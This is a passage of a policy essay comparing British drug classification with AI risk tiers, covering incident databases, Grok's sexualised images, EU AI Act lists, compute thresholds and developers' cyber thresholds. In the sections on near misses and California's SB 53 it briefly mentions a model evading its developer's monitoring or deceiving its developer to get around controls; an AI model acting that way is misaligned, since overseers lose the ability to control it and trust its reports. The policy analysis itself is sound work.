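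Outsiders could count the images on X only because the account posted them publicly. Even so, Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into the wider spread of such pictures. A regulator can run its own tests. Ofcom, the British regulator, planned to do so with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests show what the tool will do when asked, but the company still has to supply the number of people who asked.

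All this harm accounts for very few entries in a database. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the 3 million images and another, *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), for the regulator's findings in June. Counting entries would therefore make the harm appear to double when a regulator confirmed it. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid this by treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, but they too would count the images as one incident, the same as a single wrongful arrest.

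### From a count to a rate

To compare AI systems by harm per use, a regulator would need something like

*r* = (*n*/*p* − *b*) × *h* / *u*

where *n* is the number of recorded incidents, *p* is the share of real incidents that reach the database, *b* is the number that would have happened without the system, *h* is the average harm per incident and *u* is the number of uses. An incident database supplies *n*, and usually nothing else.

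For Grok's public account, *u* is known to be 4.4 million images in nine days. The baseline is harder to estimate. The account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, so its output rose 14-fold, but that doesn't show what people would have done without Grok. Other tools for faking nude pictures already existed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Some of Grok's users would have turned to these alternatives, though surely far too few to make millions of pictures in nine days.

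Attribution was easy in this case because Grok's account posted the images itself, but a fraudster who clones somebody's voice doesn't disclose which program they used. Even a report that includes the product's name may leave out which model the product was running. Toxicologists have a much easier job, since diazepam is the same compound whoever sells it.

No common scale of severity exists either. Zhang and colleagues used a model to give every incident in RiskNet one of four risk levels, but its labels matched the experts' in only 54% of test cases. The levels also come from the EU's AI Act, which ranks uses of AI rather than the damage an incident did. Saeri and colleagues' five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, would be a better measure of harm, but they would be hard to apply to tens of thousands of news stories that often don't mention how many people were hurt.

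The following figures, all invented, show how much depends on the missing numbers. Each system has 20 recorded incidents in a year.

| | Companion chatbot | Tax assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Users | 2 million | 20 million |
| Sessions per user | 500 | 2 |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 1 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The companion is ten times as harmful as the tax assistant per user, but the tax assistant is 25 times as harmful per session. Both comparisons are valid, since a parent might care about harm per user and an engineer about harm per session. Drug researchers face the same choice and have mostly settled on deaths per user, because they can count users through surveys but have no way to count doses.

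Now suppose that journalists report one in ten of the companion's incidents, because some involve suicide, but only one in 1,000 of the tax assistant's. The companion then has 200 actual incidents and the tax assistant has 20,000, which is ten times as many even per user. These counts don't measure severity, though. If each tax error costs someone £200 and some of the companion's users died, most people would still put the companion in the higher tier.

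### Harms that don't make the news

Those reporting rates are made up, but news coverage of AI is certainly uneven. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents have only one report, while the most heavily covered has 151. An incident with one report could easily have had none, so probably many more went unreported. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. These companies are huge and have many users, but Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking firms.

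News coverage can also distort trends. Newspapers report the first legal case invented by a chatbot but may not report the hundredth, so a falling count could mean that systems had improved or that editors had lost interest. With new drugs, by contrast, the early counts, like those for ethylbromazolam, are probably too low.

Better coverage would not help measure harms that are rare and enormous. A drug that kills one user in 10,000 each year will kill about 100 people in its first year if a million take it, enough for the deaths to be noticed. But a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 97% chance of causing none in three years, by which time its developer will probably have replaced it. Showing from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years of use without a catastrophe. So although a clean record is good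 evidence that a model doesn't cause common harms, it is almost no evidence about the rare catastrophes that dominate many estimates of expected harm.

Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common. In AI, a near miss might be an incident in which a model evades its developer's monitoring but hurts no one. Outsiders would seldom hear of such an incident, so a record of near misses depends on developers reporting them.

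### What mandatory reports will add

California has required some of these reports since January 2026. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

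The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition could include the kind of discriminatory hiring program that SB 53 leaves out.

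These reports should help most with attribution, because the developer knows which model was running. They should also include some events that journalists never hear about. But a deadline is only useful if somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took 11 months to find the gap in one of its safety filters.

The duties also leave out most of what the databases now contain. Few scams or false news stories would reach California's threshold, and the Grok images probably wouldn't either. The images come closer to meeting the European definition, but the European duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models, and editing photographs is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

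Outsiders may see little of the results. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems in the EU report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public. California's office will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so nobody could use them to compare models.

None of these definitions requires a developer to report how much people use the system. That gap would be the easiest to fill, because a company that hosts a model already counts its users and sessions for billing. After the Canadian investigation, X and xAI agreed to send the regulator quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that their safeguards work (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). If those reports gave the total number of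 images as well as the number of sexualised ones that got past the safeguards, the regulator could calculate a rate every three months and see whether it was falling.

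## How AI tiers in law compare with evidence of harm

Nutt tested the drug classes by comparing them with each drug's harm score, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Nobody can do the same for AI, because no panel has scored AI systems by harm. But one can examine how the tiers were chosen and whether the available evidence supports those choices. Lawmakers and companies mostly relied on judgement, as Callaghan's department did in 1970, though some of the AI rules include better ways to correct a mistake.

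RiskNet's risk levels come from the EU's AI Act, so they are of little use for checking the Act's tiers against evidence of harm. If a newspaper reports that a hiring program rejected women, an annotator who follows the Act will label the incident high-risk because the Act lists hiring, whether the program rejected five women or 50,000. Counting such labels mostly tests how accurately annotators apply the Act. RiskNet's labels also often differed from experts' labels.

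### How the EU chose its lists

The AI Act lists banned practices and, separately, high-risk uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

The evidence behind the proposal came largely from documents. For their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) surveyed cases brought before courts and data protection agencies, reviewed the literature on safety, and analysed 408 position papers from a public consultation. They found strong evidence that some uses of AI can seriously affect people's fundamental rights, and thought discrimination was perhaps the best documented of these effects. They also concluded that the risks depend heavily on how people use a system, which is a good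 reason to set tiers by use.

Evidence like this shows that a harm happens, but not how often or how severely. Renda and colleagues estimated what the new rules would cost companies by adding up the time each duty would take. The Commission said the effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money, so lawmakers had no comparable estimate of the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

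The Act defines risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity, which sounds like expected harm. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the 2021 impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating it.

The choice of method can change the ranking. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of a harm rated 100 for severity, and another has a 50% chance of a harm rated 5. Their expected harms are 1 and 2.5, so the second system ranks higher. But a regulator who estimated probabilities only for harms rated above 50 would examine the first system and ignore the second.

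Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts the severity of harm ahead of its likelihood. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however likely harm is in a given case. They also think it weighs harm against a system's purpose. For example, employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

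Setting tiers before harm has been measured is a sensible way to protect rights, because few people would want to wait for statistics before deciding whether the police may track everyone in a town square. But it means the tiers mostly reflect how serious legislators thought each use was. The Home Office defended the drug classes similarly, saying that harm was the main factor without showing how ministers had weighed it.

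### Adding a use, removing one and opting out

Unlike the Misuse of Drugs Act, the AI Act sets a test of harm for adding uses to its high-risk list (*Article 7*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It must consider 11 criteria, including how widely people use the system, how much harm it has already caused, whether people can opt out, and how reversible the result is. One criterion is the system's benefits, which the drug panels left out.

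The criteria have no weights, so two officials could agree on all 11 and still disagree about the result. Taking a use off the list is also harder than keeping it off. The Commission can remove a use only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removing it doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Suppose officials rated risk from 0 to 10, the least risky use on the list scored 4, and significant risk began at 2. A use that scored 3 would be not risky enough to add but too risky to remove, so its tier would depend on whether legislators had included it at the start.

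The Commission must also assess every year whether either list needs to change. It asked for suggestions in a consultation, and Access Now, a digital rights group, responded.

A company can take its own system out of the high-risk tier, even if the use is on the high-risk list, by judging that the system poses no significant risk. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a later assessment. The Commission's draft guidelines describe this exception as narrow, and it doesn't cover systems that profile people. The company has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it.

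Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking", choosing whichever way of measuring risk puts their system in a lower tier. A company might test a hiring program on 50 applications, see no unfair rejections and put the probability of harm at zero. But a program that unfairly rejected 5% of applicants would have about an 8% chance of passing that test (0.95⁵⁰), and almost no chance of passing one with 500 applications. A company can therefore improve its chance of a clean result by testing less. Registration helps because it at least lets regulators see which companies have opted out and ask how they tested.

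The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start date for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The dates were moved because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, not because of new evidence about harm.

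Even after the new duties take effect, a system already on the market doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Two equally unfair hiring programs could both be in the high-risk tier, but if one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second would have to comply.

### The ban on tools that undress people

The July amendments also added a ban that seems strongly influenced by recorded harm. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,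 whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, the month before people began using Grok to undress women and children. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, member states introduced the ban in their March 2026 negotiating position, and Parliament added an equivalent one at the same time. The regulation doesn't mention Grok, but it gives the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. About 11 months passed between the surge of images and the start of the ban, which is fast for European law.

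The Commission could not have used Article 7 to put image editing in the high-risk tier, because image editing isn't in any of the areas the Act lists. Legislators had to amend the Act itself. They had some evidence before Grok, since the largest deepfake forums hosted tens of thousands of sexual videos in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the original Act. But the Act as adopted did not ban the tools used to make them.

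The ban depends on a system's safeguards as well as its abilities. A company may not sell a system designed to make such pictures. It also may not sell a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Adding a filter could therefore make an otherwise illegal model legal. This comes closer to ranking systems by expected harm than a tier based on the model alone would.

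The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate for those safeguards. A filter that missed one in 1,000 of the requests behind Grok's 3 million sexualised images would still have let through 3,000 pictures. A regulator will have to decide whether a filter like that is adequate. The rule for users of such systems also has a gap, because the Act doesn't count somebody who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a "deployer". The ban therefore falls mainly on companies, and other laws have to deal with a man who makes fake nude pictures of his neighbour.

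### Compute thresholds

The AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that, after the July amendments, the EU still presumes a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips could do in a year at full speed. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

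A developer can challenge the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In that notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the tier. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. After six months, the developer can ask it to reconsider such a decision if there are new reasons.

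American states set a higher compute threshold and add a test of company size. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also use these tests. The revenue test spares companies that could hardly afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure danger. A start-up could train a very capable model with investors' money and give it away to millions of people while earning almost nothing.

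A recital to the EU's AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as one of several "relevant approximations" of what a model can do, and calls for the compute threshold to be adjusted over time. The right direction is not obvious. Developers' use of training compute had been growing about fourfold a year when the Act was adopted in June 2024. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models should have risen about 32-fold by December 2026, to roughly 3 × 10^26. But better algorithms also let developers get the same performance with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch the same level of ability should have fallen about tenfold by the same date, to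 10^24.

One of these numbers is more than 300 times the other. The right choice between them depends on whether the EU is worried about models that can do things no earlier model could, or about any model above a fixed level of danger.

### The case for compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the best defence of these compute-based rules. They admit that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause, but they think it is the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely.

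Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below it will usually end up with a less capable model. Training above the threshold is so expensive that the rule rarely affects universities or small companies.

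Estimates of risk and tests of capability would track harm better than compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the number of users is unknown until release. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to trigger notification, testing and a study of the risks, and let the results determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could also require precautions at the start, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. A compute threshold used this way is much like a roadside breath test, which can be fairly inaccurate because the police use it to decide which drivers should take a better test at the station.

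This defence depends on how good the second test is. Capability tests have improved a great deal since 2024, but developers' own safety policies, which often determine what happens after a test, scored no higher than 34% in Stelling and colleagues' review. The filter can also miss models. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using five to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25. The EU also counts the compute used for these improvements, but in 2024 they typically added only about 1% to the total, so this model would still be below the threshold.

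The law journal article goes beyond using compute as a filter and suggests that courts could treat it as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen some harm. This seems risky, because the developer of a small model could then argue that nobody expected it to be dangerous, even if it had never been tested for safety.

### Harm that needs little compute

Many harmful uses of AI don't need a large model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, used the test scores of more than 5,000 downloadable language models and found that the size needed to reach one fairly good score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri concedes that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

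Puri then took real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and broke each one into the texts, images and recordings an attacker would need. One was a scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri measured the computing needed to produce each item with models of under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then simulated whole campaigns of different sizes. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, an older type that someone could buy second-hand for thousands of dollars in total, would be enough for any of the campaigns.

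These figures are for running a model, whereas the legal thresholds are based on the compute used to train it. Models this small still usually fall below those thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold.

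The simulation shows that a lack of computing power would not stop many of these attackers, but it doesn't show that their campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all the campaigns, though other studies have found that small models can write persuasive political messages and make fake faces that people struggle to recognise as fake. A fraudster also needs victims and a way to collect the money.

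Lowering the limits would not help much, because a limit on access to chips strict enough to stop the fraudsters would block ordinary work too. Puri also measured the compute used for such work, including predicting the shapes of proteins and training software that recommends products to shoppers, and found that it took more than any of the harmful campaigns.

Heim and Koessler would leave most of these harms to other laws. The Home Office made the same argument for leaving alcohol out of the drug classes. The argument is stronger for AI, because compute thresholds are meant to identify only models that might cause harm on a very large scale, while ministers presented the drug classes as a general ranking by harm. But the argument still depends on whether the other laws work. The ban on sexual images is a promising example, because it applies to image generators of any size.

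### Developers' cyber thresholds

Companies' own thresholds should be closer to the evidence than compute thresholds are, because they refer to what a model can do. But three leading developers have handled cyber thresholds quite differently. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached "High" if it removed bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reached the threshold if it would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

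OpenAI's definition is the easiest to check, because a tester can build a well-defended network and see whether the model breaks in. Google DeepMind's is closer to what the public cares about, but applying it requires an estimate of the added harm. For Mythos Preview, estimates based on plausible assumptions ranged from about $6 billion to $330 billion a year. A company free to choose among those assumptions could probably justify placing its model on whichever side of the threshold it preferred.

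Anthropic's missing threshold was a more serious problem, because Mythos Preview was better at attacking a simulated network than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had rated "High". Anthropic's written policy didn't require any precautions for this ability, though the company may have taken some anyway.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A tier can fail to match the evidence for different reasons, some worse than others. A *contradiction* is a category that conflicts with good evidence. A *rough filter* uses a crude measure to select cases for a second check. An *early guess* is a category that somebody had to choose before there was much evidence. The table sorts the drug classes and AI tiers by these definitions, which are not a standard legal scheme.

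| Category | Kind of mismatch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LSD and magic mushrooms in Class A | Contradiction | Decades of use, and low scores from the expert panels |
| Alcohol outside the drug classes | Contradiction, if the law is meant to rank all drugs | High scores almost everywhere, but other laws apply |
| Ethylbromazolam, recommended for Class C | Early guess | Judged mainly by its chemical relatives |
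| EU bans in the original AI Act | Early guess, based partly on values | Legislators looked mainly at severity |
| EU high-risk uses, such as hiring | Early guess | Documented cases, but no rates of harm |
| Sexual image tools before December 2026 | Contradiction, since corrected | Millions of images, but no ban |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Rough filter | Developers must test the model and can challenge its tier |
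| State thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Rough filter with a weaker check | Depends more on developers' own policies |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds | Early guess about harm | Tests can show the hazard, but not how much damage will follow |
| Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold in April 2026 | Contradiction with evidence of hazard | The model had already completed a simulated attack |

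A low correlation with harm is a much weaker objection to a filter than to a final category. Suppose that five of 100 models are dangerous, and that 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, exceed a compute threshold. The correlation between exceeding the threshold and being dangerous is only 0.34, about the same as the correlation between harm and the drug classes once alcohol is left out. Yet regulators can examine 20 models instead of 100 and still cover 80% of the dangerous ones. The 16 harmless models above the threshold have to go through some tests, whereas a person caught with a mild drug in Class A can go to prison without the court first checking whether the drug belongs there.

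A filter is therefore better judged by how many dangerous models it misses and what happens to the harmless ones it catches. The EU could answer part of this by publishing how many developers challenge the presumption and how many succeed. If nobody succeeded, the threshold would in practice be a final category, and the low correlation would matter much more.

A tier based on an early guess can also end up contradicting the evidence if nobody revises it. Callaghan's department put LSD in the top class without a fresh study of its harm, which was perhaps excusable for a drug that had become popular only a few years before. Expert panels in several countries have since given LSD low harm scores, but it is still in Class A. The same could happen with the EU's list of high-risk AI uses. Once the duties apply, incident reports may show that some listed uses do very little damage, but the Commission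 could remove them only if it concluded that they no longer pose any significant risk.

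## Who sets the category, and when evidence is overruled

Better evidence about a drug changes its class only if ministers act on it. In the best-known disputes since 2004, when ministers rejected the ACMD's advice, they always chose a stricter class than it recommended. AI developers mostly choose the tiers of their own models, so one might expect their mistakes to be on the lenient side.

### British decisions since 2004

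| Drug and year | ACMD's advice | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis, 2004 | move from B to C | moved it to C |
| Cannabis, 2009 | keep in C | moved it back to B |
| MDMA, 2009 | move from A to B | kept it in A |
| Khat, 2014 | do not control | put it in C |
| Ketamine, 2014 | move from C to B | moved it to B |
| Nitrous oxide, 2023 | leave out of the classes | put it in C |
| Synthetic cathinones, 2026 | keep in B | kept them in B |
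| Ketamine, 2026 | keep in B | still undecided in May 2026 |

Ministers moved cannabis down to Class C in 2004 on the advice of the ACMD and the Police Foundation, a think tank. The foundation thought the law was doing more harm than the drug, partly by giving large numbers of people criminal records. Five years later Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, moved it back up, although the ACMD had advised that its harm was closer to that of other Class C drugs. As Wood-Blake recounts, Smith told MPs it was reasonable to consider police priorities and public perception as well. Gordon Brown, the Prime Minister, didn't want to signal that cannabis was acceptable.

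MDMA had been in Class A since 1977, when officials knew little about its effects and some assumed it was a hallucinogen. The ACMD concluded that it did less harm than heroin or cocaine, and that some of the harm came from other drugs people took with it or from overheating in nightclubs. Ministers kept it in Class A anyway. The ACMD also thought the Act's penalties would be out of proportion to the harm from nitrous oxide, and another law already banned selling the gas for its effects. Ministers put the gas in Class C largely because of complaints about antisocial behaviour.

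Ministers often follow the council in cases that attract less publicity. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, accepted its advice on synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, in *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* (2026). Four months earlier, in *Further response letter from Sarah Jones MP to the ACMD* (2026), she had agreed to put a group of new cannabinoids in Class B. The UK government also accepted Class C for two veterinary sedatives. But in all these cases the council had advised adding or keeping a control. Jones turned down three other recommendations on cathinones, including regular analysis of the street drug "monkey dust". All three would have taken money from existing budgets, while accepting a class costs much less.

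Ministers move drugs to a lower class far less readily than to a higher one. The only well-known downgrade, of cannabis, lasted five years. Methamphetamine went up to Class A in 2007 and has stayed there. Every drug placed under a temporary ban has also ended up under permanent control, according to the ACMD's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for using evidence* (2025). Ministers may have chosen the right drugs to ban, since Coulson and Caulkins found few false alarms among early decisions. But a minister who moves a drug down can also expect blame for later deaths, while the people harmed by a strict class, such as a student who loses a job over a conviction, rarely make the news.

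Ministers don't always prefer the stricter option, though. Gossop and Hall (2009) point out in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* that ministers have often declined expert advice to raise alcohol taxes. Higher taxes would affect millions of voters who drink and the large industry that sells to them.

### Nutt's removal

Early in 2009, while ministers were considering the advice on MDMA, Nutt published a journal article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused a serious injury about once in 350 outings, and that ecstasy caused serious harm about once in 10,000 uses. The comparison covered only immediate harm per use, so it couldn't settle MDMA's class, but Nutt mainly wanted to ask why society tolerates one risk and punishes the other. Smith reprimanded him for making the comparison.

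Nutt returned to the subject in July, in a lecture at King's College London. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that he said smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited him, published an edited version of the lecture on 29 October. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith as Home Secretary, dismissed Nutt the next day.

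Johnson told the Commons that he had no complaint about the council's work. According to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*, he objected that Nutt had failed to see that a chair's role is "to advise rather than criticise" policy, and had started a debate in the national media without notifying the Home Office. In the dismissal letter, excerpted in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Open letter to the Home Secretary*, he wrote that a chair's comments inevitably appear to implicate the whole council. Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt* reports that he later conceded that officials had known in advance about the article and the lecture, but denied misleading MPs.

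The think tank Civitas defended Johnson in *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009). It saw no high-handed suppression of free speech, because Nutt had accepted obligations when he agreed to chair the council. This argument has some merit. If the chair of an official body campaigns against a policy, the public may struggle to tell the chair's view from the body's, and ministers may become less frank with their advisers.

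Yet dismissing Nutt also discouraged other scientists from advising. Two council members had resigned within a week (Corbyn 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*), and the total reached five (Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, *Warning*). The following February, ministers and leading scientists were still arguing over new rules for advisory bodies (Dyer 2010, *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership*). Nutt's supporters objected to a rule that stopped the council's chair from saying in public that the evidence contradicted a minister's decision. Few of them denied that ministers could reject the council's advice.

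### Ketamine in 2026

In January 2025 the Home Office asked the ACMD whether to move ketamine to Class A. A year later the council advised leaving it in Class B, partly because ketamine's poisonings and deaths were in line with that class (ACMD, 2026). The council was worried about lasting damage from heavy use, but it had already established those harms in its 2013 assessment.

The decision was far from unanimous. In the ACMD's *Ketamine*, the majority listed the likely drawbacks of putting the drug in Class A. Users might avoid treatment for fear of prosecution, young people with other problems would get criminal records, and higher prices might lead dealers to adulterate the drug. The council acknowledged that evidence linking these effects to reclassification was limited. It was more confident that reclassification alone would not substantially reduce use or harm.

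Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, were disappointed that ketamine stayed in Class B. Jacques (2026), in *APCC 'disappointed' at failure to reclassify ketamine as Class A drug*, quotes their spokesman David Sidwick, who argued that moving it to Class A would warn the public, deter users and attract money for enforcement and treatment. He said that ketamine use among people aged 16 to 24 had risen by 231% since 2013, and that 244 death certificates had named the drug as a cause since it entered Class B in 2014. He asked ministers to overrule the council, as they had over nitrous oxide.

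Sidwick's figures show that the problem has grown, but they are awkward evidence for a stricter class because most of the period they cover came after ketamine had already been moved to a stricter class in 2014. The ACMD (2026) made the same observation in its letter to ministers. Use might have grown even faster if ketamine had stayed in Class C. The Home Office could have tried to find out, but Jones (2025) confirmed in *Ketamine*, a written answer to Parliament, that it had never assessed how the 2014 move affected use, prices or supply.

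Ministers had also talked to families of people who died after taking ketamine, according to the Home Office's *Ketamine* (2026). The families' experience deserves a hearing, but bereaved relatives don't all want a stricter class. The chair of Transform, which campaigns for drug reform, lost her own daughter, and the group says overruling the council would be "reckless and shameful". Drug Science, the charity that grew out of Nutt's independent committee, also welcomed the advice in Barnett's *Drug Science Responds to the ACMD’s Review of Ketamine Use and Harms*. In May, Jones said in another written answer, also titled *Ketamine* (2026), that ministers would respond as soon as possible.

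### The case for letting ministers decide

If the ACMD's advice bound ministers, an appointed council would in effect decide how long courts could imprison people. Harm scores depend on value judgements, on which pharmacologists have no special authority. A Home Secretary has to defend the choice of class in Parliament, and voters can remove the government at the next election.

Ministers have to consider the effects of a drug's class as well as the effects of the drug itself. Heavier penalties might deter some people from using or selling it. Suppose most users of a moderately harmful drug would give it up if the penalties rose, while users of a more harmful drug are dependent and would carry on. A minister who wanted to reduce total harm might then put the milder drug in the higher class, which a panel that ranked the two by harm would call a mistake.

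Smith also cited uncertainty when she announced the decision on cannabis in 2008, telling MPs that she would err on the side of caution where the future harm was in doubt. Stronger cannabis was spreading, and nobody knew its long-term effects on mental health. If the caution proved unnecessary, Parliament could move the drug back down, but it couldn't undo any psychotic illness that resulted from waiting.

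The argument about accountability is the strongest of these, and the ACMD accepts it. The council states in its procedure that the final decision is for the government, which may consider factors outside the council's remit. The argument about deterrence depends on evidence that ministers have made little effort to collect. When the ACMD looked for British studies on whether a drug's class affects how risky people think it is, it found only ones more than ten years old, which showed no correlation. The British Crime Survey recorded a fall in cannabis use while the drug was in Class C, from about 11% of adults in 2003–04 to about 8% in 2008–09. Neither this fall nor the later rise in ketamine use under Class B looks like deterrence, though neither trend proves that the drug's class caused the change.

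Caution is a good reason to control a new drug quickly, but it was a poor reason to keep MDMA in Class A after more than 30 years. It would be more persuasive in general if the government moved drugs to a lower class once doubts about their harms were resolved.

### Separating the harm ranking from the penalties

Even a minister with good reasons for a strict class needn't present it as a measure of harm. In *Drug classification: making a hash of it?* (2006), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed a scientific scale of harm, separate from the penalties for possession and dealing. Scientists could then move a drug on the scale without changing anybody's sentence, and a minister could set a penalty for reasons other than harm without misdescribing the danger.

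The Home Office kept the classes and penalties together. It also dropped a review of the whole system that Charles Clarke had promised as Home Secretary in January 2006. Transform still asks for that review. Separating classes from penalties wouldn't stop ministers from ignoring the evidence, but it would make it easy to see when they did. People would still have to agree on a scale, and the committee's proposal doesn't solve any of the problems with adding different harms together.

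The ACMD has since moved away from ranking. Under its 2025 procedure, members use one matrix for health harms, from overdose to dental decay, and another for social harms, from lost jobs to damage in the countries that produce the drug. They describe the harms in words and try to agree on an overall judgement. The council considered Nutt's 2010 method but rejected it, because ranking drugs isn't its goal and it found no evidence that scores are more meaningful than structured descriptions.

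Members then consider 14 factors to recommend a class, including how many people use the drug, its value as a medicine, whether police need a possession offence and what unintended effects control might have. Considering unintended effects partly answers the complaint by Caulkins and colleagues that harm rankings ignore what a change in the law would do. But the factors have no weights, so a critic can't tell how much each one counted. The council also describes Class A as typically for drugs with the greatest risk of harm and Class C for those with the lowest, so it is still ranking drugs, but into three classes instead of 20 places.

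The council also considers how it has treated similar drugs before. This helps keep its recommendations consistent, but it can also preserve an old mistake. The council would start by comparing a new relative of LSD with LSD itself, a Class A drug, however mild the panels think LSD is. The council reviews each recommendation after ten years, or earlier if new evidence appears.

### Do developers place their own models too low?

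OpenAI, not a minister, decides whether its models are "High" for cyber risk, under a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Other leading developers do much the same. A high tier can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release, but if the tier is too low, most of the harm falls on other people. So one would expect developers to err on the low side.

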